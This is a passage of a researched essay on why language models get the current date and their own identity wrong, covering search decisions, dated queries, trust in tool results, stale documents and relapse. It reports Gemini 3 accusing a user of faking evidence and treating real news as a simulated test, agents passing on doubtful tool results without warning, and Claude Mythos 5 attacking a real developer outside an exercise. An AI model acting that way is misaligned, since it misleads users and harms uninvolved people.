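Some complaints about quality may have had a real basis. Willison (2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic acknowledged that a bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September 2025. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic said it had fixed both. A user who correctly noticed worse answers during those weeks could still have been mistaken in thinking an older model had written them.

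A wrong name is weaker evidence that an older model has been swapped in for a newer one if the newer model often gives that name too. Suppose the older model names itself correctly 90% of the time, and the newer model gives the older model's name 60% of the time. The older name is then only 1.5 times as likely after a swap as without one. Seeing it would raise an estimated 2% chance of a swap to about 3%.

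A company's name is usually better evidence, because most models rarely get it wrong. In *Bug*, another Cursor thread, a user reported that changing the selected model updated the label but not the model that answered. Someone then selected four models in turn and asked each which company had made it, and all four answered correctly (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI). This is fairly good evidence that switching worked in that test, but the question could not have revealed a swap between two Claude models. Asking can also raise false alarms. One person who saw reports of Claude Opus 4.8 calling itself Qwen assumed dishonest resellers were to blame, then got the same answer through Anthropic's official API.

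A model can learn even a full model identifier from training data, because such identifiers appear in public documentation and code. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user argued that training could explain a vague answer such as "I'm a Claude model", but not the full identifier `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. The user thought it must have come from Antigravity's own software or from a different model. Kimi K3 is a counterexample, because it produced `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` in Greenblatt's tests although it is not a Claude model.

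The provider's records are better evidence than the model's answer. Cursor asks users who notice poor results to send the request ID, which identifies a single exchange. Users still depend on the company they suspect, though, and one user in *What the hell?* posted a request ID and got no reply from a moderator.

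## Whether a model searches, and how a wrong date distorts the query

The wrong dates and names described so far mostly came from models answering from stored knowledge. A search could correct many of these errors, but an outdated belief can affect whether a chatbot searches and what it searches for.

### The Maduro tests

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Both suggested that the user might have heard misinformation.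 *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, notes that accurate news reports were already online, and that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and explained them by training cutoffs. The ChatGPT version it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center instead blamed "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools", because ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when given the same prompt on 5 January, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

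The two explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the failure. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's stored knowledge was wrong, but not why two other chatbots got the answer right on the same day. No model's training data could have included a raid from that morning, so those two must have received newer information, almost certainly from a search. The Tow Center is therefore right that the cutoff alone does not account for the failure.

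WIRED's own repeat test is weaker evidence that ChatGPT decides inconsistently whether to search. It was a single attempt made two days later, when there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have changed something in the meantime. Marcus tried ChatGPT only a couple of hours after WIRED's first test, found the problem gone, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched it. A chatbot that searches on some attempts and not on others would produce the same results without any patch. Asking the question many times within the same hour would have helped to separate these possibilities, but neither account describes such a test. The accounts also don't establish that ChatGPT skipped the search on 3 January. It might have found true reports and rejected them, as models have done in other cases.

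Perplexity attributed its failure to a different cause. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. The deciding step was apparently *routing*, the automated sorting of questions before or while a model answers them. CJR points out that companies do not disclose how their routing works. Anthropic is more open than most about its instructions to Claude, but it publishes the system prompt only for some chats with search turned off, so outsiders can't read what it tells Claude about when to search.

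The Tow Center also objected to the phrase "expected behavior". OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will decide whether to search based on the question. The Tow Center argues that failing to search on a simple news question is therefore a product defect, and that users should not have to anticipate it. The objection has merit because users could not have foreseen the error, whatever its cause.

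### How an error can prevent its own correction

A search costs time and money, so it makes sense to search only if the answer from memory is likely enough to be wrong. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its answer, *c* the cost of a search and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. Searching is then worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If a wrong answer is five times as costly as a search, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 80%.

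The right level of confidence depends on the date. Suppose somebody asks Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 for Google's newest model, and that Google has a 10% chance of replacing its newest model in any month. The model's training data end in January 2025. If it assumes that one month has passed since then, its stored answer has a 90% chance of still being correct, and it has no reason to search. In fact thirteen months have passed, and the chance is

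0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25.

At 25%, the model should certainly search. The wrong date makes an outdated answer look current, so the model has no apparent reason to look for a newer one. It can't discover the mistake by examining its confidence, because that confidence is based on the same wrong date.

Real models may not calculate anything like this. But developers want to avoid pointless searches, and a model that has learned to skip them when its training seems to supply the answer will behave in much the same way. It will be least likely to search where its outdated knowledge is most detailed. The year is an extreme case because few facts appear as often in training text, so a model may be no more likely to look it up than the capital of France.

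### How often models search

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) measured when commercial models search. It used 400 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "not enough information to answer". Half were about facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as the authors knew, came after every model's training cutoff. The other half covered general knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates trade in conventional arms. Without search, every model answered at least 98.5% of the general questions correctly.

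The researchers then gave each model its own company's search tool. The results for three models are below. Problems in the testing software made the results for two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, impossible to interpret.

| Model | Searched on general questions | Searched on news questions without a time cue | Searched on news questions with a time cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 82% | 98% |
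| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 77% | 99% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 2% | 34% |

A time cue is a word or number such as "2025", "recent" or "latest". The first two models searched selectively, and both were much more likely to miss a question that lacked such a cue. The researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the results, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern matters for questions about AI models. A model from 2024 would need to search to answer both "What is the latest OpenAI model?" and "How good is GPT-5.2 at translation?", but only the first question contains a cue.

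Mistral Small's results count against the idea that overconfidence is the main reason models don't search. It did not search on 152 of 191 news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", so it apparently recognised that it lacked the answer and still did not search. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. The researchers had told it to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may have discouraged searching, but Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction and searched on 90% of the news questions.

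*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares when models need a tool with when they call one, using a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The models called tools too often in some settings and too rarely in others. A developer who corrects a model's confidence may therefore still have to train it to call a tool when it is unsure.

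Models also often search when they don't need to. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) estimated what models could solve without tools by having them attempt each problem 1,024 times. It found that they often underestimated their own knowledge and used tools for problems they could have solved alone. ChatGPT made the opposite mistake about Maduro, but both mistakes come from misjudging when stored knowledge is enough.

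Making a model search every time would have drawbacks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions with an answer but worse at declining questions without one. The problem was greatest in reasoning models, when search results were poor, and in long conversations, where one unnecessary search led to more. "Which version are you?" can be a question without an answer, since the web may contain no information about which model is running.

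Most of this research does not test the hardest case for a model with an old cutoff, a question whose answer in the training data is now out of date. Many of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions concern details that had never been reported before, such as a one-day fall in the price of a precious metal in New Delhi. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) is optimistic, but the hardest factual tasks in its benchmark involve invented people and events that cannot occur in any training data. A model may detect that it has no information about an invented event. When it recalls last year's newest model, it has no similar cue to search, because the memory is complete and was once correct. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each gave a wrong answer without searching on only 2 of the 200 news questions, but the rate could well be higher for questions whose answers have changed.

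These are also small, fast models from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. So the figures are better evidence of what affects the decision to search than of how often today's leading models make the wrong decision.

### How a wrong year selects its own evidence

Even a model that searches can fail to learn the date, because it may put the wrong year in the query. For example, a model whose system prompt gives no date might assume it is 2024 when it is actually October 2025.

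1. A user asks which language model is best for summarising long reports.
2. The model decides to search and, wanting current results, writes the query "best language models 2024".
3. The search engine looks for pages that match those words. It returns rankings from 2024, which recommend GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
4. The model compares the pages with its stored knowledge. They describe 2024 as the present and name models it already knows, so it finds no disagreement.
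5. It recommends GPT-4o as one of the newest models and cites the pages.

The answer is no better than one from memory, but the user now has more reason to trust it, since it comes with sources.

Without the year, the query would have been "best language models", which would not have steered the search engine towards 2024. Newer rankings would probably have appeared near the top. One page from September 2025 that discussed GPT-5 would have been enough to show that the year was not 2024, provided the model accepted the page as accurate.

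The pages in the first search are weak evidence about the date because the query selected them. Suppose the model starts out 90% confident that it is 2024 and not 2025, which is odds of 9 to 1. It searches with "2024" in the query, and none of the ten results is newer than 2024. If it really is 2024, this was certain to happen. If it is 2025, it was still likely, say 80%. The odds should rise only slightly, to

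9 × (1 / 0.8) = 11.25,

or about 92%.

Now suppose that the query had contained no year. In late 2025, ten results with nothing newer than 2024 would be very unusual, say a 2% chance, so they should raise the odds to 9 × (1 / 0.02) = 450, or 99.8%. A model that overlooks the effect of its own query will apply this second calculation to the results of the first search, and become almost certain of the wrong year from evidence that should barely have changed its estimate.

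### Outdated years in real queries

Many coding assistants display their search queries, so users have often noticed them adding an old year. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (30 May 2025), a Cursor user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to add "2024" to every search, including "supabase cli macos homebrew 2024", a query about installing a database tool on a Mac. Telling the model the date seemed to help. The added year is also consistent with the drop in Sonnet 4's scores on news questions after December 2024.

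The user asked why Cursor did not add the date to its instructions. Someone replied that this was not a bug because the prompt contained no date, and that adding one could cause problems when the user's files contained other dates. That is a real risk, but without a date the model uses the year from its training.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had the same problem. In the blog post *Fix Claude Code adding 2024 to web searches*, deepakness (2025) shared another developer's fix. It is a *hook*, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, in this case just before the tool sends a search. As its name, "update-search-year", indicates, it corrects the year in the query. It doesn't change the model's belief about the date, so the model may still misread the results.

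The problem was still occurring in October 2025, when another Cursor user asked for advice on organising a project and the agent searched for "Cursor IDE best practices 2024". The thread, *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), also mentions daily logs that the agent had written with the wrong year. Cursor replied that this was a limitation of the underlying models and suggested a project rule stating today's date. The other suggestion, a tool that fetches the date, is better because a rule with a fixed date is wrong the next day.

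In *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking* (2026), the error had grown to two years. A user asked how colleagues should export performance data from their applications, and Cursor's Composer 1.5 searched for instructions with "2024" at the end of the query, though the question had not mentioned a year. Cursor replied that it had fixed this problem before and that the problem might have returned with this model.

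These are individual complaints, so they can't show how common the error is. How much it matters also depends on the topic. Instructions for installing a Mac program may hardly change in a year, so a page from 2024 could still be good, but a list of the best AI models from the same year is nearly useless.

### Google's advice

*Gemini 3 プロンプトエンジニアリングガイド* (2025), a Japanese guide from December 2025, reproduces an instruction that Google published for developers who use Gemini 3 Flash. Under this instruction, the model "MUST follow the provided current time (date and year)" when it writes search queries for time-sensitive questions. The next sentence is "Remember it is 2025 this year." A separate line gives the model its January 2025 cutoff.

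Supplying the date was apparently not always enough, since the model was also told to use it in queries and the year was then repeated. The Stanford experiments on stated and implied years also suggest this. A model that is also given its cutoff can work out how much time its training data do not cover.

The instruction can become outdated. *Break an Agent task down with structured prompting*, a guide by the software company Tabbit based on a June 2026 version of Google's page, has the same text with "2026" in place of "2025". A developer who copied the older version and did not update it would have been giving the model the wrong year from 1 January 2026. Tabbit recommends having the application insert the current date each time it runs. It also notes that Google's page gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much the instruction helps.

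### When the date filter is wrong

Some search tools accept a date range in addition to the query. The model fills in the earliest and latest publication dates, and the tool returns only pages published between them. A wrong year does more harm here than in the query, because a filter that ends on 31 December 2024 excludes all newer pages, while "2024" in a query only makes them less likely to appear. With that filter, all ten results in the earlier example would have been certain to be old in either year, so they would carry no information about the current date.

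In chat-ui, the open-source chat interface from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, models filled the date range of their searches with old dates from their training data. The developers' note for *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, from early 2026, traces the fault to one phrase in the search instructions: "use actual year for past events, not today's year". The phrase was meant for questions about history, but models treated it as a general ban on the current year.

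The instructions already included today's date in ordinary form. The developers removed the ambiguous phrase and told models to use historical years for past events and the current year for current topics. The range should now end today unless the user asks for something else. The developers also added the date in the format the filters require, such as 2026-02-25, so a model can copy it without converting it.

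An empty filter would often have been safer than a wrong one. Google similarly treats missing optional details in a search as a low risk in a general template for AI agents, and instructs the model to search without them.

### An experiment with dated search tools

*Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) deliberately restricted search dates. The researchers collected abstracts of papers recognised as scientific breakthroughs between 2000 and 2024, hid half or three-quarters of the words at random, and had models fill in the gaps using Google searches. In one experiment, the cutoff date for search results was three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. The researchers scored how close in meaning each completed abstract was to the original.

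The search date affected the results, but less for more capable models. When a search returned little useful information, the models completed the abstract from stored knowledge. A wrong date filter could have the same effect on a question about today by removing the pages that would correct the model. The model would then rely on the outdated knowledge that may have produced the filter.

In a second experiment, the model could choose among search tools that each covered a single year. By default, it chose the one for the most recent year. When the researchers told it to reason step by step about which information was relevant, it tried more years. The scores below are for abstracts with half the words hidden, and higher scores are better.

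| Model | Year of papers | Default | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2003 | 0.732 | 0.640 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2015 | 0.794 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2003 | 0.888 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2015 | 0.783 | 0.859 |

Reasoning about dates helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one. Both models are now very old, and current ones probably choose dates much better. The task was also easier in one respect than working out the current year, because the model could see a list of the available years and the subject of the abstract offered clues about which to choose. The papers were famous, so the models had probably read many of them in training, which would make the search date matter less.

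### Years that a query needs

Removing years from queries would create other errors. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) tested search agents on Chinese law, where the correct answer depends on when the events took place. For example, the rules on probation eligibility lead to opposite conclusions in 2009 and 2023. Standard agents rarely included a time limit in their searches, while one trained for this task did so consistently. The models were most accurate on law from around their training cutoffs, in 2021 and 2022, and did worse on later provisions.

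A wrong year can also come from an earlier search. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) includes two-stage questions, in which an agent must identify someone or something from a past event and then find its current status. A comparable question would be "What is the newest model from the company that released GPT-4o?" The first search brings up pages from May 2024, and the second has to look for pages from today. Agents often kept using the date from the first search. The researchers added a "Time Anchor", an instruction to prioritize the current date over dates in the results, and accuracy on these questions rose to 40.4%. Google's instruction guards against a year left over from training, but an agent that searches several times also has to keep track of which dates belong to past events it has just read about.

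## When a model accepts what it finds

Even when a good query returns current pages, the model may not accept them. In November 2025, Gemini 3 rejected a user's evidence that it was 2025, then accepted the date once it had searched the web itself.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model would not believe the year was 2025. In his own account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy says the model "kept inventing reasons" why he must be tricking it.

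He gave it articles and images from 2025, and it called them all fake. It accused him of using generative AI, argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that AI had made them.

Karpathy later realised he had forgotten to switch on the Google Search tool. Once he switched it on, the model searched the web and had what he called "a shocking realization" that he must have been right all along.

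### What changed between the two stages

The most obvious change is who supplied the evidence. A user who wants to fool a model can fake an article, and can fake ten almost as easily as one. Suppose a model is 99% confident that it is 2024, which is odds of 99 to 1. Suppose also that 2% of users would offer fake articles if it were 2024, and that every user would offer real ones if it were 2025. The articles reduce the odds to

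99 × 0.02 ≈ 2,

so 2024 is still twice as likely. More articles from the same person hardly help. Fooling the search tool is much harder. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of it returning pages from 2025 during 2024, the odds would become 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, or about 500 to 1 in favour of 2025.

This calculation justifies some caution about Karpathy's articles, but not Gemini's certainty that they were fake. It also doesn't explain how the model found signs of forgery in genuine thumbnails.

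The number of independent pages may also have mattered. Karpathy had chosen every item himself, whereas a search could return pages from many publishers who had no part in the argument. The model could also choose its own checks, such as looking up an event Karpathy had not mentioned.

Two less obvious changes could have had the same effect. Karpathy suspected he had been given an earlier version of the model with "a stale system prompt", and switching on the tool may have added newer instructions, perhaps including the date. He also doesn't say whether he continued the same conversation. A new one would not have included the model's earlier denials.

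A single anecdote isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. An experiment could test them by giving a model the same pages in three ways: pasted in by the user, returned by a search the user worded, and returned by a search the model worded. Researchers would have to repeat each version many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same evidence. Some users of Gemini 3 reported that it doubted even its own search results.

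A model can also accept a user's evidence without changing its mind about the date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user described showing the model a picture from a security camera. The model said the year was wrong. The user eventually convinced it that they were sending information from 2025, but it still believed the present was April 2024.

### Evidence from users and from tools

Experiments on other questions suggest that the user's role matters less than the Karpathy episode might imply. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four leading models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. The researchers then added a sentence supporting a wrong option and varied who it was attributed to.

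The models followed a credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, far more often than the user's own opinion. They were also very likely to follow an answer from a lookup tool, and most models followed it nearly as often when the user merely reported that a tool had given it. How good the evidence seemed mattered much more than whether it came through the tool itself.

The experiment differs from Karpathy's test in ways that could matter. Its users made one short claim and did not argue, and the researchers forced the model to call the tool, so it could not choose what to check.

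Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. When the user contradicted them, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. With a source described as trustworthy, the figures rose to 98% and 27%. In half of these cases the model had started with a wrong answer and the new information was correct, so Opus rejected correct information as well as false claims.

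Shapira and colleagues found a related trade-off in two small open models. They set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to the models accepting users' false claims. The models then also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these were right. Training a model to resist users' false claims might therefore make it harder to correct about the date.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to name an item's colour code or abstain. The task was invented, so the model had no stored answer. When a tool result contained a wrong code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. It never adopted a wrong code that appeared only in one of its own earlier messages. When Bronder marked the tool result as "unchecked", the model still adopted the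 wrong code in 15 of 24 trials.

The tool result lost its advantage when Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one from a tool and one in plain text. The model adopted the wrong code in all 60 plain-text trials and in 57 of the 60 tool trials. Presenting something as a tool result may add authority, but plain text can be just as persuasive if the model has been told to inspect it.

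In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and gave the correct answer every time. This fits the idea that Gemini accepted the year because it could check for itself. But the run had no matching group in which a user supplied the result of the check, so we can't tell whether choosing to check made the difference.

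*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) altered the results of web searches and other tools, and found that AI agents often adopted the false content even when they could answer correctly without it. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning text but still passed it on to the user without a warning. Telling agents to verify results reduced the problem.

### Confidence and plausibility

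Earlier research, including *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), showed that false information in the context can override a model's correct answer. Newer studies look more closely at what makes this likely.

The evidence is mixed on whether models resist new information when they are confident in their stored answers. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), five models received a single source that contradicted what they had learned. Four of them followed the source 97% to 100% of the time when they were unsure of the stored answer, and 94% to 99% when they were confident. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that outside evidence could overturn correct answers even when models were strongly confident in them.

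Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found more resistance in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked about the same fact. Larger models kept their stored answer more often. In 17 of the models, facts about frequently mentioned countries were clearly harder to override, but this pattern disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Since training text mentions the year constantly, a model that follows the pattern should be especially hard to correct about the year.

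Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. For one model, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed how often it gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. A result from one wording may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model treats a web page.

The high rates in *Three Regimes* also come from tests that did not prompt the model to recall its stored answer, whereas an argument about the year does. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), earlier work with genuine corrections found that updates failed more often when the model's wrong answer already appeared in the context. Each time Gemini insisted that it was not 2025, it may have made its next denial more likely.

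*Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on stored knowledge when the information in their context was less plausible. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-line statements with coherent passages of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words), all 31 models followed the context more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

A model that believes it is 2024 could doubt a genuine article from late 2025, even though the article is long and coherent and so should be persuasive by this measure. To the model, every new product and event in the article is another unlikely claim, so more detail could make the article look more like careful fiction.

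Google Cloud warns of a similar problem in its prompting guide. When a hypothetical scenario contradicts real-world facts, Gemini 3 "may revert to its training data rather than your prompt". The guide's example is a prompt claiming that crabs have never existed. The warning is about false scenarios, but a model with a January 2025 cutoff may be unable to tell them from true news.

The guide's remedy is to tell the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth, and that it must treat anything missing from that context as untrue. This would probably make a model accept pages from a later year. It would also make it accept outdated or false pages, and stop it from using stored knowledge that could show they are wrong.

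### Dates, sources and agreement

A model that relies on its search results still has to identify which ones are current. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law or software documentation had changed. They gave models a document that was once correct but no longer applied. When the models were not told to trust the document, it overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. In a stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5. The four open models accepted matching up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time.

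The researchers then took 50 of these cases and kept the document the same while changing the date of the question from one when the document still applied to one when it did not. Dates alone had little effect on the models' answers. But when the prompt included the date the old guidance stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

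Questions about AI models usually lack this help. A page from May 2024 that calls GPT-4o OpenAI's newest model has a publication date, but it can't include the date when the claim will stop being true. The reader has to infer that from the publication date, which the models did badly.

Dates have more influence when a model compares several pages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and had seven older models rank them by relevance. The models moved passages with newer dates up the list, in one case by 95 places. A preference for new pages would help with questions about the latest model, but it also favors old text that a website has labeled with today's date.

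Agreement among pages can also be misleading. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. Most preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media accounts. But when the researchers repeated a table from one social media account, all 13 preferred it to the government's table.

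Two different accounts with identical tables had about the same effect as one account repeated. When the researchers listed both accounts above a single table, the models kept siding with the government. They were responding to repeated text rather than the number of sources. Repetition could help a model accept the current year, because many accurate pages state it, but ten copies of one mistaken article could be just as convincing.

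### Facts that changed after training

Most of these experiments used false claims or invented facts. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied a situation closer to that of a model with an old training cutoff. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and company executives, and tested six models with a search tool. Every prompt included the date.

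Search raised the models' accuracy at judging whether a claim was true by 27 to 42 percentage points, and they answered 86% to 95% of direct questions correctly. These results suggest that models usually accept true updates about ordinary facts, so Gemini's refusal to accept the year was probably not typical of how models treat search results.

The remaining errors often came from reading too little. Models gave an outdated answer 6.4% of the time when they relied only on the short extracts in the search results, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna ran a single search, opened nothing and cited an old article on PayPal's site to confirm that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

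Models that open more pages may be better models, so the comparison doesn't prove that reading prevents errors. In a more direct test, researchers put the right Wikipedia page into the prompt. The table shows how often each model then agreed with an outdated claim about sport.

| Model | Had to find the page | Page already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
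| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Qwen3 still made many errors even when its prompt included the current page. To find out why, Walters and colleagues gave it prompts containing both an outdated claim and the current page, and tracked how strongly it favored each club from layer to layer. When it answered wrongly, the page had often influenced the earlier layers, where the new club was ahead, but the old club overtook it in the final layers.

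### How long a correction lasts

A search changes the model's context but does not change its weights. When the user starts a new conversation, the search results are gone and the model returns to its old belief. The same can happen within a long task if the software removes or summarises earlier text to save space. Some products let a model save notes for later conversations, but a saved date soon becomes outdated.

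A model may state the new year and still reason from the old one, even while the search results remain in its context. Similarly, in experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, the implied year often didn't follow the stated year. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found a similar weakness in multi-step reasoning. Supplying correct facts that contradicted a model's knowledge often helped only a little, and sometimes made its answers worse.

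The other danger is relapse, in which a model accepts a correction and later goes back to the old answer. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep track of a value that changes several times in one conversation. In one set of tests, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave an earlier value of the same item in 331 of its 333 errors. The model usually still had the new value, since in a related test with dialogues the researchers could read it from the model's internal activity when the answer was wrong.

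Mentioning the old value again made relapse more likely. When the researchers moved such a mention closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 15% to 37%, even though the text clearly described it as a past value. GPT-4o made no such errors in this test. A long argument about the year leaves many mentions of the wrong year in the context, which could have the same effect on a weaker model.

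Stronger models can track far more changes, but they still have limits. After 256 changes, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini were right every time. On logs of 2,048 linked operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. A single correction of the date is much easier to track.

Studies of changed instructions report mixed results as a conversation continues. In *StateWise* (2026), small models followed a revised instruction less and less over later turns, but the rate at which they returned to the old one stayed between 9% and 13%. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) withdrew instructions from coding assistants and found that the assistants sometimes still followed them several turns later. The rate ranged from 10% to 65% in a stress test, but stronger models did not relapse.

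Telling the model to disregard earlier parts of the conversation only partly removes their influence. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), users pressed models to accept wrong answers and then told them to ignore the pressure. The wrong answers often remained much more likely than in a fresh conversation.

None of these relapse experiments involved today's date, and their old values and instructions came from the conversation. A wrong year comes from training, so it remains in the weights even if nobody mentions it again. That could make relapse more likely, but a recent search result also competes with fewer values than there were in the long logs Guo and colleagues tested. To measure relapse on the year, researchers would have to correct a model once, continue the conversation for a long time, and periodically ask questions whose answers depend on the year.

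## When a model dismisses true results as fiction or a test

A model can take a correct answer from its search results and still treat those results as fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the February 2026 post in which a user questioned Gemini 3 Pro about current events, has the clearest examples. The model could search the web and its prompt gave the date, but its reasoning text kept describing the present as an invented scenario.

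### Gemini 3 Pro and the news of 2026

The user first asked who led the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense since September 2025. Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth. Its reasoning text, however, treated the search results as possible "alternate reality or satire" because they had dates from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. One suspect source was SpaceForce.mil, although only the US military can use .mil web addresses.

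Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional when the user asked which language models were the most advanced. It then considered how such "fictional projections" might affect people's expectations of AI. The user also asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. Gemini decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing how it handled information about the future. It treated the date in its prompt as further evidence. It then planned to answer as if the results were true, adding a disclaimer only if necessary.

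The last question was about the most surprising events of 2026 so far. Gemini considered a faulty clock, a request for predictions, and "a future model with future data". The third was close to the truth, but Gemini concluded that the user wanted a forecast written as current news. That plan could have mixed real events with invented ones. The post doesn't include Gemini's answer. The user wrote that Gemini "nearly always" reached a reasonable answer in the end, and complained mainly about the wasted time and computation.

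These are one user's examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurred. It was probably not rare in that product, since the question about the Department of War was the first one the user thought to try for the post. The user also saw only summaries of the reasoning text, which may differ from what the model wrote.

Gemini 2.5 had behaved similarly a year earlier. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user told it that the date was 29 March 2025 and sent a link to a clock website. The model replied that the site gave a date in May 2024. When the user sent a screenshot of their phone, the model called the date on it "hypothetical". In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, the model concluded that it was 20 June 2024, partly because it could not open a news article with a later date. It took this as a sign that the article had not been published yet, although pages fail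 to load for many reasons. It also said it had checked the date on several live sites, but it may have received old copies of those pages or made up the checks.

There is little evidence on whether models still dismiss true results as fiction or a test in ordinary searches in late 2026. An undated forum post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes a coding assistant that added made-up links to a user's website and then explained that it thought 2026 had not happened yet. The Gemini app gave the same user working links. The coding assistant may never have searched, so it may just have had the wrong date and not dismissed any results.

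A model can respond to unfamiliar information more sensibly. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the computer it was running on listed version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, which it did not know. It said the version might have come out after its training cutoff, or the number might be a typo or a quirk of that system. It then suggested checking the kernel's official website or a second machine.

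### Evidence of a model's own release

A model usually has no record of its own launch, so one that dismisses unfamiliar news as fiction would probably dismiss the announcement of its own release too. There are very few published examples of this. Gemini listed "a future model with future data" as a possibility, so it was at least considering that it might be newer than it thought. The search results about advanced models probably mentioned Gemini 3 Pro as well, but the post doesn't quote any reaction from the model to its own name.

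The nearest documented case involves Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a cybersecurity exercise, during which it attacked a real software developer unconnected to the exercise. Mythos 5 described this person as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation without internet access and asked the model whether the developer was real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

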